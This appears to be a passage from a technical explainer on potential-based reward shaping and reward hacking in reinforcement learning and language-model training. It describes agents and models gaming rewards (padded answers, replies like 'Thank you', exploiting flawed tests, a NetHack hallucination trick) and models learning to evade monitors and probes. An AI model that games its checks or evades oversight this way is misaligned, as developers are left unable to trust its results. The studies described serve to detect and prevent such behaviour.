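The researchers therefore also tried a version of ADOPS that phases the correction in, from nothing at the start of training to full strength at the end. In Montezuma's Revenge, all versions of ADOPS scored higher than the earlier corrections, but only the phased version beat the plain bonus by a statistically significant margin (p = 0.038 over 20 runs). This is modest evidence of an improvement, because the researchers compared three versions with the plain bonus. The result does show that a correction can protect the task reward without making the agent worse at exploring, which none of the earlier corrections managed in this game.

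### A potential over what the agent knows

Lidayan and colleagues object to taking curiosity bonuses back at the end of an episode, because what an agent learns in one episode is still useful in the next. They instead make the potential a function of the agent's knowledge. In their model, called a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, the agent does not know which environment it is in, and the state consists of its physical situation and everything it has observed since training began.

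The value of a state that includes what the agent has observed can be split into two parts. The value of opportunity is what the physical situation would be worth to an agent that had learned nothing yet. The value of information is how much more the agent can earn because of what it has observed. Exploring an empty part of a maze has value of information because it narrows the search. Watching random images for an hour has none, however surprising they are, but a bonus for surprise rewards the agent for it anyway, which explains the television exploit.

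A designer can now use a potential to reward knowledge. Let Φ be the number of different cells the agent has visited in all its training, and let γ be 0.99. If the agent knows 20 cells, entering a new one earns 0.99 × 21 − 20 = 0.79. Entering a familiar one earns 0.99 × 20 − 20 = −0.2, so shuttling between two known cells loses points.

In meta-learning, an outer program improves a learning algorithm and scores it by the total reward it collects over a lifetime of learning, in tasks drawn from a fixed range. Lidayan and colleagues prove that a bonus can guarantee the best learning algorithm in every such problem if and only if it is a difference of potentials over histories of the lifetime. When these differences are added up over a lifetime, all the potentials cancel except that of the initial history, before the algorithm has done anything. The theorem extends both halves of the one by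 Ng and colleagues.

One test of this method used a gambling task with two levers, one paying off 10% of the time and the other 90%. The learner had ten pulls and did not know which lever was which. At first, the outer program produced learners that kept trying both levers for too long. A potential equal to the number of pulls of whichever lever had paid first corrected this sooner, and the learners still became optimal. Adding that number directly to the reward as a bonus instead produced final learners that stuck with the first lever that had paid, even if it was the 10% lever.

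For ordinary reinforcement learning, the guarantee is weaker. The designer wants a policy that does well in each episode, but knowledge carries over from one episode to the next. After telescoping, the potential at the end of the episode remains, and the agent can raise it by discovering something. Lidayan and colleagues therefore require a potential that never falls and has an upper limit. For any chosen amount ε, new discoveries must then eventually add less than ε. From that point on, the policy that is best with the bonus is at most ε worse than the best policy for the task.

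Suppose there are 100 levers, and only one gives a reward, which is 10 points per pull. The potential is the number of different levers the agent has tried, and γ is 0.9. Once the agent has tried them all, every pull adds a bonus of 0.9 × 100 − 100 = −10. The right lever then gives 0 points in total and any other gives −10, so the right lever is still 10 points better, as it is without the bonus. In the experiment, agents with this potential tried more levers than agents without a bonus and still settled on the right one. Agents with a direct bonus for varied behaviour kept switching between the right lever and others.

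The theorem gives no time limit, so in a large world the agent may still be finding new states when training stops, and until then discoveries can outweigh the task reward. Episodes that can end early need extra care because a large, constant potential rewards the agent for finishing quickly, just as giving every exit the same potential did.

Finishing quickly is the right strategy in Mountain Car, where the car must first climb the opposite slope to gain speed. When agents received a direct bonus for distance from the valley floor, they learned to avoid the goal and keep collecting the bonus. Using distance as an ordinary potential preserved the best policy but did not speed up learning, perhaps because the car lost points whenever it rolled back. When the potential was instead the greatest distance reached so far, smoothed over training, the car lost almost no reward by rolling back, and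 agents learned to reach the goal sooner.

A bonus for prediction error can go down as well as up, so it does not fit the theorem directly. Lidayan and colleagues propose splitting it into two potentials. One depends on the agent's state and equals the prediction error of a model that no longer learns, which draws the agent towards unfamiliar places. The other equals the best accuracy the learning model has reached so far on a fixed set of examples. An agent that stays in front of the television gains nothing from the first potential, because its state does not change, and cannot keep gaining from the second, because the model's accuracy cannot keep rising there. The designer may update the fixed model and the examples only between episodes.

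### Hallucinating the goal

All these methods protect the task reward from the bonus. They do not help if the task reward itself is flawed, and a good bonus may make the agent more likely to find the flaw. The best documented case is an agent in NetHack, the dungeon game in which other agents camped on the early levels.

In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) gave a language model pairs of messages from the game, such as "The door opens.", and asked it which was the better sign of progress. They used its answers to train a smaller network to score messages, and the scores became an intrinsic reward that shrank each time a message recurred in an episode. In one task, the agent also earned 50 points for finding the oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down. With both rewards, the agent succeeded in about 30% of episodes. No earlier method had made meaningful progress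 on this task without human demonstrations.

But the agent almost never went below the first level. It survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen. It killed the mold and ate the corpse. While it hallucinated, other monsters changed their appearance at random, so it waited near one without attacking. If the monster came to look like the oracle before the effect wore off, the game's success check accepted it, and the agent got its 50 points.

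The success check relied on appearances, a flaw that existed before anyone added a bonus. Yet agents trained on the task reward alone never found it. Klissarov and colleagues explain that the intrinsic reward gave the agent new abilities, which it used to exploit the task reward. Agents trained on the intrinsic reward alone were cautious, fought well and survived for a long time, and the exploit requires both fighting and survival skills. The bonus may also have led the agent to the corpse more directly, since messages offering it a corpse to eat were among those with the highest scores. Klissarov and colleagues call the result "misalignment by composition" because the behaviour appeared only when the two rewards were combined.

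An extra bonus can lead an agent to an exploit it would otherwise have missed. Whether it does may depend on details that seem unimportant. When the researchers reworded their instructions to the language model without changing the meaning, the scores changed slightly. The agent then learned to go down the dungeon and look for the real oracle, even though the success check still had the same fault.

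Motif's bonus is not potential-based, but making it so would not have removed the exploit, because any advantage in task reward that hallucinating had would have remained. If the potential-based bonus had also taught the agent to fight and survive, it might still have led the agent to the yellow mold, as the original bonus did. The fact that weak agents have never exploited a task reward therefore does not show that the reward is sound, since they may only have lacked the skill.

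Klissarov and colleagues also tried a task in which finding the oracle counted only if the agent was not hallucinating. Agents using the same method still did well, though they succeeded less often.

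## Does potential-based shaping prevent reward hacking in language-model training?

Potential-based shaping can stop a language model from padding its answers to collect more reward, but few methods that cite Ng and colleagues' theorem get this protection. Some keep a nonzero potential at the end of the answer, which breaks the theorem's conditions. In others, the training algorithm would cancel even a correct potential, so the shaping would have no effect.

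A language model writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a decision process. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the current state with that token added. The episode ends when the model writes an end marker or reaches a length limit. The discount factor is usually 1, and the task reward usually comes only at the end, for example 1 for a correct answer to a maths problem and 0 for a wrong one.

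The text only grows, so the model never returns to an earlier state and cannot go in circles as the bicycle did. But it can keep adding sentences, and if every acceptable sentence earns a bonus, a long answer full of them can earn more than a short one that solves the problem.

Such bonuses usually come from a process reward model, which scores each step (often a line or a paragraph) of a written solution. Researchers hoped the language model would learn from these scores which steps had helped. According to Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, process reward models are often better than models that score only complete answers at picking the best of several finished solutions. Their advantage in reinforcement learning is less clear, and they can suffer from severe reward hacking.

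### Padding an answer with good steps

Suppose a process reward model scores each step from 0 to 1. A wrong answer has 20 padded steps that restate the problem and check trivial sums, each scoring 0.8. A correct answer has 5 sound steps, each scoring 0.9. If the training program adds up the scores, the wrong answer gets 16 points and the correct one gets 4.5, or 5.5 with the extra point for a correct result.

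Now suppose the potential of the text so far is the score of its latest step, and the prompt has a potential of 0.5. In the padded answer, the first step gets a bonus of 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, the other 19 get 0, and ending the answer gets −0.8. In the sound answer, the first step gets 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, the other four get 0, and ending the answer gets −0.9. The bonuses total −0.5 for each answer.

| Reward for the whole answer | 20 padded steps, wrong result | 5 sound steps, right result |
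|---|---|---|
| Result only | 0 | 1 |
| Result plus the sum of the scores | 16 | 5.5 |
| Result plus differences, last potential kept | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| Result plus differences, end potential zero | −0.5 | 0.5 |

In the third row, padding no longer increases the reward, because the bonus depends only on the last score. But the model can still gain reward by finishing with a sentence that the process reward model scores highly. In the fourth row, the right answer leads by exactly 1 point, as it does without any bonus.

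### Is a process reward model a potential?

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) calls process reward models a direct application of potential-based shaping. That is true only if the rewards are differences between scores and the potential at the end of the answer is set to zero. Using the scores themselves as rewards, as in the second row, does not carry the guarantee of potential-based shaping.

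A bonus's potential-based form does not prove that it prevents reward hacking either, because in text generation every step reward can be written as a difference of potentials. Only one path leads to any given text, so we can define Φ as the sum of the rewards along that path. For the padded answer, Φ rises from 0 to 16 in steps of 0.8, which match the step rewards. The diamond test of Jenner and colleagues cannot detect the problem, because two different texts never grow into the same one. The only remaining test is whether the potential returns to zero at the end, which here would subtract 16 points from the model's reward on its last token.

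Process reward models also differ in what their scores mean. Liu and colleagues distinguish scores for a step's correctness from scores for its value, meaning the chance that the solution will end in a right answer. Value scores are a natural potential, unlike correctness scores, because they describe how promising the text is so far. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, correctness labels record whether a step is correct, which does not necessarily tell us whether the model is on the right path. For example, "7 is a prime number" is correct in any solution, including one where it is useless.

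Yang and colleagues warn that each added shaping term gives the model something new to exploit. But shaping with a potential that ends at zero doesn't change which policy is best, even when the potential's scores are poor.

### When training compares whole answers

Much current training uses group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, say eight, and the program gives each a reward r. It then computes the advantage of each answer,

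A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group,

and makes every token in answers with a positive advantage more likely and every token in the others less likely.

With γ = 1 and an end potential of zero, an answer's shaping terms add up to −Φ(prompt). All the answers in a group have the same prompt, so shaping shifts their rewards by the same constant. If four answers are right, with a reward of 1, and four are wrong, with a reward of 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5 and the advantages are +1 and −1. With a prompt potential of 0.5, the rewards become 0.5 and −0.5. The mean falls to 0, the standard deviation stays at 0.5, and the advantages are still +1 and −1.

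The related method RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other answers in the group, which also cancels the constant. In both methods, adding a correct potential to the reward for the whole answer therefore does not change training. If a published method adds a bonus in this way and training changes, the bonus did not telescope to a constant.

Some newer methods compute the mean over answers to many prompts, whose constants differ. Suppose the potential of a prompt is the model's chance of solving it, 0.9 for an easy prompt and 0.1 for a hard one. A right answer then receives a reward of 0.1 on the easy prompt and 0.9 on the hard one. This can reduce the noise in training, because an expected success counts less than a surprising one. But it still doesn't favor one answer over another on the same prompt.

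Potentials can have more effect if the training program credits each step separately. For a step that starts from the text s, the shaped rewards from there to the end of the answer add up to R − Φ(s), where R is the reward for the result. When Φ(s) is the chance of success from s, this credit is positive if the answer did better than expected and negative if it did worse. The credit still depends on everything that happens after the step.

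A program can give faster feedback by crediting each step only with the change in potential it causes. This is accurate if the potential equals the true chance of success, but it removes the protection against a wrong potential. Suppose the chance of success and the potential are both 0.5 at the start of a solution. A useful lemma raises both to 0.7, while an impressive restatement of the problem leaves the chance at 0.5 but mistakenly raises the potential to 0.9. The restatement then earns 0.4 and the lemma 0.2. If the program had also counted later rewards, the restatement would have earned an average of 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and the lemma 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. A later loss cancels the false gain, so the theorem protects only a learner that counts that loss against the step that caused it.

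### What happened when researchers summed the scores

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) tested summing step scores in *Stop Summation*. They trained a process reward model on a public set of human judgements about solution steps, then used it to train a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on about 8,000 maths problems. With summed scores, training collapsed at training step 25. By step 80, the model's average on five maths benchmarks had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before training. Adding a reward for correct results on a tenth of the problems did not prevent the collapse.

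The language model had learned to describe how it would approach a problem without solving it. One of its earlier answers shows why. That answer had three planning steps, all with high scores, followed by six solution steps, some of them wrong. Each step's credit was the sum of its own score and all later ones, which gave the planning steps 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82. The first solution step was sound and scored 0.90, but its credit was −0.17 because of the errors that followed. If the model had stopped after the planning, its total would have been 2.71 instead of 2.54.

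This exploit differs from padding because the answers leave out work instead of adding filler. Both are possible because the sum of the scores depends on which steps the model writes, whether or not they lead to a solution.

Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum of the step scores with their minimum, so an answer's score is that of its worst step. In the padding example, the padded answer scores 0.8 and the sound one 0.9. They approximate the minimum by multiplying each step score r by a weight proportional to exp(−r/T), with T = 0.1, and adding up the results, which gives the lowest score nearly all the weight.

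| Training reward | Average on five benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 39.5% |
| Sum of the step scores | About 30% at step 80 |
| Minimum of the step scores | 49.3% |
| Correct results only | 48.3% |
| Minimum, plus correct results on 10% of problems | 53.3% |

The last three figures come from the best version saved during training. The methods that used the minimum reached the same accuracy as the reward for correct results in about 30% as many training steps. The combined method's 5-point lead over rewarding correct results alone is less solid than it looks, because 4.5 of those points come from a single benchmark, AMC 2023, which has only 40 problems. The combined method also came first with two other starting models, though by smaller margins.

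Using the lowest step score as the reward is not potential-based shaping. The lowest score so far could serve as a potential, with each new step earning the change in it, but Cheng and colleagues keep its final value as the reward. They needed to because training on step scores alone involves no other task reward, and a potential by itself would have left the model nothing to learn from.

The new reward could also be exploited. Around step 270, the process reward kept rising while the share of correct results dropped sharply. The model had begun to answer maths problems with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. A process reward model reads from left to right and scores each step without knowing whether anything will follow. These openings contained no step it would mark as wrong, so there was no low score to bring down the minimum. Cheng and colleagues saw this failure in every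 run that relied on the process reward model alone, and consider it unavoidable with models of this type.

In another variant, the program subtracted the average step score of the other answers from each step's score. This penalized answers for having more steps, so the model learned to write everything as one step, which left no separate steps to judge.

A reward for correct results on about 800 of the 8,000 problems kept training stable when Cheng and colleagues combined it with the minimum. On those problems, using the scores as potentials should also work against the "Thank you" answers, since they would receive no reward for the result and the final shaping term would subtract whatever the process reward model had given them. On the other roughly 7,200 problems, potentials would leave no training signal. The experiment did not include potentials that end at zero, so it shows that summing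 the scores is harmful but does not test this remedy.

### A potential that taxes long steps

*SHAPE* (Ai, Shan and colleagues, 2026) starts from a true potential and deliberately changes it. The method divides each solution into segments, usually eight. At each boundary, it makes the model stop reasoning and answer within 16 tokens, repeats this several times, and uses the share of correct answers as the potential. It checks these answers against the known solution, so the model cannot raise its potential with text that merely sounds good. The estimate is rough. With eight attempts and a true one-half chance of answering correctly, it is typically off by about 0.18.

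The credit for a segment that takes the text from s to s′ is

A = R + α[γₖΦ(s′) − Φ(s)],

where R is 1 for a correct result and 0 otherwise, and α is 0.3. The factor γₖ depends on the length of the segment. It falls in a straight line from 1 for a very short segment to 0.9 for one of a chosen reference length, and stays at 0.9 beyond that.

Ai and colleagues acknowledge that this gives up policy invariance in theory. They want to change the best policy, because the original reward takes no account of how long an answer is. The bracket can be split in the same way as a bonus with the wrong discount factor:

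γₖΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = [Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] − (1 − γₖ)Φ(s′).

The last term penalizes length. If a segment raises the potential from 0.5 to 0.75, the whole expression is 0.175 when the segment is the reference length and 0.2125 when it is half as long.

Ai and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee than policy invariance. If α is below 0.5, any correct solution earns a higher total reward than any incorrect one. With α = 0.3, a correct solution earns at least 0.7 and an incorrect one at most 0.3. The proof compares individual solutions, not policies, so a less accurate policy could still earn a higher average reward. Suppose a short correct solution earned 1.1, a long correct one 1.0 and an incorrect one 0. A model that always gave long, correct solutions would average 1.0, while one that gave short solutions and was right 95% of the time would average about 1.05.

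The experiments nevertheless showed gains in both accuracy and length. The comparison covered three models with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters and five maths benchmarks:

| Model | GRPO | SHAPE | Change in answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 52.1% | 54.7% | −32% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 55.6% | 59.4% | −31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.4% | 77.5% | −23% |

Too strong a discount can penalize real progress. When Ai and colleagues let γₖ fall as low as 0.7, performance collapsed, and they think the model cut its reasoning short to avoid the discount penalty. At 0.7, a segment that raises the chance of success from 5/8 to 7/8 earns 0.7 × 0.875 − 0.625, or about −0.01. Müller and Kudenko described the same problem with small improvements in ordinary potentials. Ai and colleagues derive a safe lower limit of 0.875 for γₖ from a rise in the chance of success from 7/8 to 1.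 The limit is not sharp, since a minimum of 0.8 changed accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition problems by less than a point.

Ai and colleagues also credit the tax with ending hopeless attempts early. With GRPO, many answers to hard problems reached the limit of about 32,000 tokens, often in repetitive loops, and SHAPE almost eliminated this. But the tax is proportional to the potential, so a segment that ends with no chance of success is not taxed, however long it is. The tax alone therefore cannot explain why the model gave up sooner on problems it could not solve.

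The SHAPE paper compares its method with an earlier one, MRT, which credits each segment with R + α[R − Φ(s)]. It argues that MRT invites "sandbagging", in which the model deliberately gets into a bad position to collect a larger bonus for recovering. The formula does not support this, because Φ(s) is already fixed when the segment begins. It therefore changes the credit for every possible continuation equally, and the segment that led into the bad position gets no share of the later bonus. In training, the share of segments that lowered the potential fell steadily with SHAPE, while with MRT it fluctuated and sometimes rose sharply towards the end. Either sandbagging or unstable learning could explain the MRT pattern. SHAPE does have the advantage of immediately penalizing a segment that lowers the chance of success.

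### A diversity bonus that does not cancel

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, reward a model for answers that differ from others in the same group. Their method, DIVER, measures diversity, d, by comparing either the answers' wording or the formulas in them. The bonus for each token is γd(s′) − d(s), and they state that this form leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

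The bonuses over an answer of T tokens add up to γᵀd(answer) − d(prompt). The prompt has a diversity of zero, so the total is γᵀd(answer). With γ = 1, an answer with a diversity of 0.6 earns a bonus of 0.6, as if the program had added the answer's diversity directly to the reward. This is the error that Grześ found in episodes with several exits, except that here the model influences the last potential by choosing what to write.

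The proof in the DIVER paper follows Ng and colleagues' proof for action values, which subtracts the next state's potential from its value. After the last token, no actions are left and the value is zero by definition, so the subtraction is valid only if the final potential is also zero. A second difficulty is that an answer's diversity depends on the other answers in its group, so it is not a fixed function of the text.

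If Hu and colleagues had set the final potential to zero, every answer would have received a total bonus of zero, and GRPO would have trained the model as if there were no bonus. DIVER can work only because its bonus changes the objective.

Hu and colleagues expected that the model might exploit the bonus, so they added safeguards. They capped the diversity of each answer at 0.65, multiplied it by 0.1, reduced that factor during training, and gave the bonus only for correct answers. The last condition proved essential, because when they gave the bonus for all answers, or only for wrong ones, the answers grew much longer and test accuracy fell severely. A penalty for length stopped the growth, but accuracy remained poor.

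A bonus of at most 0.065 can do this damage even when a correct result is worth 1, because GRPO divides each reward's distance from the group mean by the group's standard deviation, which can make a small difference large. Suppose all eight answers to a hard problem are wrong, and the bonus is 0.06 for four of them and 0.04 for the rest. The mean is 0.05 and the standard deviation is 0.01, so the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as between right and wrong answers in an evenly divided group. On problems the model cannot yet solve, the bonus would therefore train it at full strength to give different answers. If only correct answers earn the bonus, all eight receive zero and the group has no effect on training.

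With the safeguards, the best version of DIVER averaged 43.1% on six maths benchmarks, compared with 40.7% for a version of GRPO without the bonus. On three benchmarks from other fields, it averaged 58.8% against 55.2%. A preference for varied correct solutions may well be worth having, but the correctness condition and the limits on the bonus keep the model from exploiting it, rather than the theorem.

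### When the grader is the task reward

In much of language-model training, no program can check whether an answer is good, so developers train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers and use its scores as the task reward. Chu (2026), in *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adds a learned bonus to such scores, partly because language models exploit the blind spots of reward models. Chu also states that the bonus preserves the policy that is optimal for the original scores. These aims conflict because, if that policy exploits a blind spot, it remains optimal after the bonus is added.

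The bonus does not have this property. Chu writes it as a sum of potential differences and argues that, because the sum depends only on the first and last states, it does not depend on the policy. But in text generation the last state is the finished answer, which the policy wrote, so the sum does depend on the policy. Chu also admits that the learned bonus has the potential form only approximately, and describes the remaining error as beneficial.

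The results agree with the check for group comparisons. Chu trained an 8-billion-parameter model with GRPO, and the bonus raised its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following, from 84.3% to 90.8%. Its accuracy on a set of maths problems rose from 44.5% to 53.4%. A bonus that telescoped to a constant would have cancelled within each group, so these gains must come from a change in what the training rewards. That change may be an improvement, but the theorem does not guarantee that.

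A correct potential would leave the faults of the reward model in place, even with the usual safeguard. Developers normally subtract a penalty, weighted by a number β, for moving away from the model's original behaviour. The best policy then gives each answer a probability proportional to

(its original probability) × exp(reward / β).

Suppose a flattering answer and an accurate one are equally likely before training, the reward model scores them 2 and 1, and β is 0.5. After training, the flattering answer is e² (about 7.4) times as likely as the accurate one. Adding potential-based shaping leaves this ratio unchanged, as it did for the parcel robot that sometimes chose badly.

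Programs that check results can also miss flaws in answers. In another of Cheng and colleagues' runs, with step scores at double weight, training collapsed at step 365. Four steps earlier, the checker, which looked only at the final result, had passed the first long and highly repetitive answers. The researchers tried giving such answers no reward, but the model learned to repeat itself in ways their repetition test missed. The task reward did not penalize the repetition in these answers, and adding a potential would not have changed that.

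## What works against exploits that shaping cannot remove?

Removing an exploit that raises the agent's task reward requires changing the ranking of policies, which means deliberately giving up policy invariance. In recent experiments, the most dependable approach was to fix the flaw in the environment or in the grader (the program, model or person that scores the agent's work). Penalties also worked when the designers knew the exploit well enough to detect it reliably.

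The honest policy must come out ahead of every exploit that the agent could learn, including those nobody has noticed yet. Four kinds of repair can achieve this, and they demand different knowledge from the designer:

| Repair | What it changes | What the designer has to know | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the task reward | The reward for certain steps | Which outcomes people prefer | The new reward has faults of its own |
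| Penalise or forbid the exploit | The reward for detected cases, or the permitted behaviour | How to detect the exploit | The agent learns versions that escape detection |
| Fix the environment or the measurement | What the agent can do, or what a sensor reports | How the exploit works | Other flaws remain |
| Improve the grader | Which work scores well | What good work looks like | The better grader still has blind spots |

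### Correcting the reward

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) treats the true reward as the proxy plus a correction g:

r(s, a, s′) = r_proxy(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′).

The method learns g from people's preferences between examples of behaviour. It is designed to correct only steps that the proxy overrates, because overrating accounts for most known exploits. The designer doesn't have to describe the exploit in advance, but someone has to see an example of it and prefer different behaviour.

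Comparisons between complete episodes with the same start can't reveal a potential-based part of g, but errors in that part don't matter because they would not change the ranking of policies.

In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) removed the harmful part of a reward instead. They studied language models that had learned to score well with a reward model by, for example, padding their answers or refusing harmless requests. Their method doesn't need access to the reward model. It trains a network to pick out the trained model's answer from a set of five, where the other four come from the model before training. The network's score estimates what the training rewarded.

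A sparse autoencoder, which splits a network's internal signals into many separate features, breaks this score into a sum of contributions. One feature might respond to restating the question, another to stock refusal phrases. The researchers then look at a small set of known exploits and mark the features that contribute far more there than usual. The repaired reward is

(sum of the other features) − η × (sum of the marked features),

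where η sets the strength of the penalty.

In a test with a known true reward, the original model had a true score of 3.52 and a proxy score of 5.38. After training on the repaired reward, the true score rose to 4.38 and the proxy score fell to 4.79, which narrowed the gap from 1.86 to 0.41. In a separate test, the model refused 8.2% of harmless requests, down from 23.4%, and still refused about 91% of harmful ones.

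Dropping the marked features without penalising them left a larger gap of 0.62, probably because the extra training also discouraged the model from moving far from its existing behaviour, so habits that were no longer rewarded could persist. The method needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of an exploit, so it cannot target one that nobody has recognised.

### Penalising what a monitor detects

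In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) prepared a detector before the exploits appeared. They trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on programming problems whose test program had three weaknesses. The instructions described the weaknesses and told the model not to use them, but after ordinary reinforcement learning it often used them.

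The detector reads the model's internal activations while the model writes. It uses representational effective theory, a method that condenses the activations into a few numbers whose current values can predict their next ones. Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained one of these numbers to indicate an exploit. Another language model wrote the training examples, in which a solver used an exploit, considered one and rejected it, or solved the problem honestly.

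Without the detector, an answer earns up to 1 point for its format and 4 points for passing the tests. With the detector, each flagged token gets −4, and an answer with at least 20 strongly flagged tokens loses the reward for passing. For example, ignoring format, an exploiting answer with 100 tokens, 30 of them strongly flagged, would average −1.2 per token, while an honest answer would average 4 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Ustaomeroglu and Qu call this reward shaping, but it is not potential-based, since the model never gets the lost points back.

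Over 720 training steps, exploits stayed near zero in all three runs. The models also solved more unseen problems honestly than models trained without the detector. A linear probe, a much simpler detector that takes a weighted sum of the activations, worked equally well, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer the more complex detector for this purpose. A third detector also flagged ordinary text, and training with it collapsed by step 90.

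The results were much worse when the researchers put the detector's score directly into the loss function, the quantity that training minimises. The training algorithm could then calculate how to change the model's activations to lower the score. With three of four detectors, exploits returned in every run, and with the fourth they returned in one run of three. By step 720, none of these detectors flagged known exploits that the researchers fed through the trained models. When the penalties were in the reward instead, the detectors still flagged nearly all of the same examples after training.

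### When the detector is only a proxy

A penalty makes the detector part of the reward, and any exploit the detector misses keeps its advantage. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small language model on programming problems with a loophole and penalised answers flagged either by a probe or by a larger language model acting as a judge. Both detectors were accurate before training, but most runs still ended with the model exploiting the loophole.

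Simulated detectors did as well or better at the same or lower accuracy. These had access to the correct labels but gave the wrong one at random in 10% or 30% of cases. The difference lies in the pattern of the errors. An exploit in this task earned 3.5 points if the detector missed it and 0.5 if the detector caught it. With random errors in 10% of cases, the average was

0.1 × 3.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.8,

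while an honest attempt earned about 1.25.

Now suppose a real detector also catches 90% of exploits at first, but only 20% of one uncommon variant. That variant earns 0.8 × 3.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 2.9 points. Training makes it more common, so the detector catches a smaller share of exploits overall. A designer therefore needs to know the detector's catch rate on the variant it handles worst, which can't be read from an average measured before training.

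Heavier penalties suppressed more exploits but gave the model a stronger incentive to evade the detector. Wong and colleagues therefore also tried dropping flagged answers from training, which gives the model less information about what the detector flags. When the detector was a probe, this stopped the model from learning to shift its activations to evade it, but exploits that the probe had missed from the start still spread. When the detector was a judge, dropping answers did not help. More capable judges lost less accuracy during training.

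Training on easier problems also made the exploit less likely. Without any detector, the model learned it in every run on the hardest set of problems and in 60% of runs on the easiest set, probably because honest attempts succeeded more often there.

Differences in training data may explain why these probes failed while Ustaomeroglu and Qu's approach succeeded. Their training data included text about the exact exploits in question, while the failed probes were trained on other kinds of data. When Wong and colleagues trained a probe on exploits from earlier runs of the same task, it did suppress them. The two studies used different models, so the comparison is rough, but both suggest that designing an effective penalty requires detailed knowledge of the exploit.

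### Closing the flaw

In *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) compared several responses to the same detector. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 256 programming tasks whose tests had various flaws. The detector checked what the submitted program did when it ran and did not use the model's explanations.

| Response to a detected exploit | Exploits during training | Unseen tasks solved within eight attempts |
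|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 21.7% |
| Remove the task from training | 44.6% | 21.7% |
| Give the answer no reward | 0.14% | 38.3% |
| Leave the answer out of training | 0.23% | 40.0% |
| Repair the environment | 0.06% | 46.7% |

The last three responses nearly eliminated exploits, so the main advantage of repair was that the model learned more. Each figure appears to come from one training run, and part of the difference may be due to chance.

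The side effects of each method plausibly explain the difference. The detector raised false alarms, mostly for correct programs that ran slowly, so withholding the reward punished more than ten times as many correct answers as real exploits. Leaving answers out of training gave the model less practice on hard tasks, where most passing answers were exploits. Removing whole tasks was worst, because even one false alarm could remove a task, and only 5 of the 256 tasks were left by step 55.

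In the repair method, the exploiting answer keeps its reward, and a second language model proposes a change to the environment. A program accepts the change only if the task description stays the same, the exploit now fails, and a known correct solution still passes. These conditions also protect against false alarms, because if the detector has flagged a correct answer, the change would have to make that answer fail while the known solution still passes. Tests that treat all correct answers alike cannot do that, so the program rejects the change, as it did for all 448 proposals that came from false alarms.

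Some exploits were possible because the tests covered too few inputs. In one task, the tests contained only the numbers 3 and 7, for which the right answer is 1. The model learned to answer 1 for every number that is one less than a power of two, which is wrong for 15. Better security could not fix this because the model had not tampered with the tests. Lu and colleagues instead generated new inputs and looked for disagreements between solutions that had passed. They used these disagreements to write more tests, which cut exploits on such tasks from 22.3% to 2.1%.

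Designers can also improve graders that judge quality. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, trace many exploits to compressing a complicated objective into a single number. They survey remedies such as scoring each quality separately, writing a checklist for each task, and requiring graders to give reasons. They warn that a fixed collection of exploits encourages designers to tune their filters to those already known, and they recommend training models to search for new ones.

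Repairs made before training are rarely enough. When Lu and colleagues had a model repair each of 256 tasks separately in advance, it fixed only 9. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports 305 fixes to 114 collections of training environments in a single run, even though the developers had audited the environments beforehand. Once the hide-and-seek agents described by Dharna and colleagues could no longer run away forever, they found errors in the simulated physics and learned to ride on boxes and push ramps out through the walls of the play area.

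Closing flaws in an environment doesn't necessarily make the task harder for an honest agent. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which tests models that are already trained, stricter environments reduced exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% of attempts, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%.

### Closing two flaws out of three

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) studied what happens when designers repair a reward after a model has learned to exploit it. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, a programming model with 14 billion parameters, on about 3,200 competition problems. The reward was the share of tests passed in an incomplete test program with three known flaws, each of which let wrong programs pass. They measured real success with a complete test program, which they did not use in training. They counted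 an answer as an exploit if it scored at least 80% on the flawed tests and less than 10% on the complete ones.

At first, the model's real success rate and its pass rate on the flawed tests both rose. The real success rate peaked at 49% around step 100, then fell to 12%, while the pass rate on the flawed tests rose to 86%. The researchers counted exploits as frequent from the first of two consecutive checks with an exploit rate of at least 25%, which was at step 164. The exploit rate eventually approached 65%.

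The model could recognise the exploits well before it used them often. At each stage of training, the researchers showed it the same set of solutions and asked whether each was correct, whether a limited test program would accept it, and what could explain a mismatch. Two other language models graded the replies. Clear assessments of correctness became common around step 27, predictions about the tests around step 47, and explanations of the exploit around step 103. Among versions of the model that exploited the tests less than 5% of the time, those that did well on all three questions exploited them 37% of the time, on average, twenty steps later.

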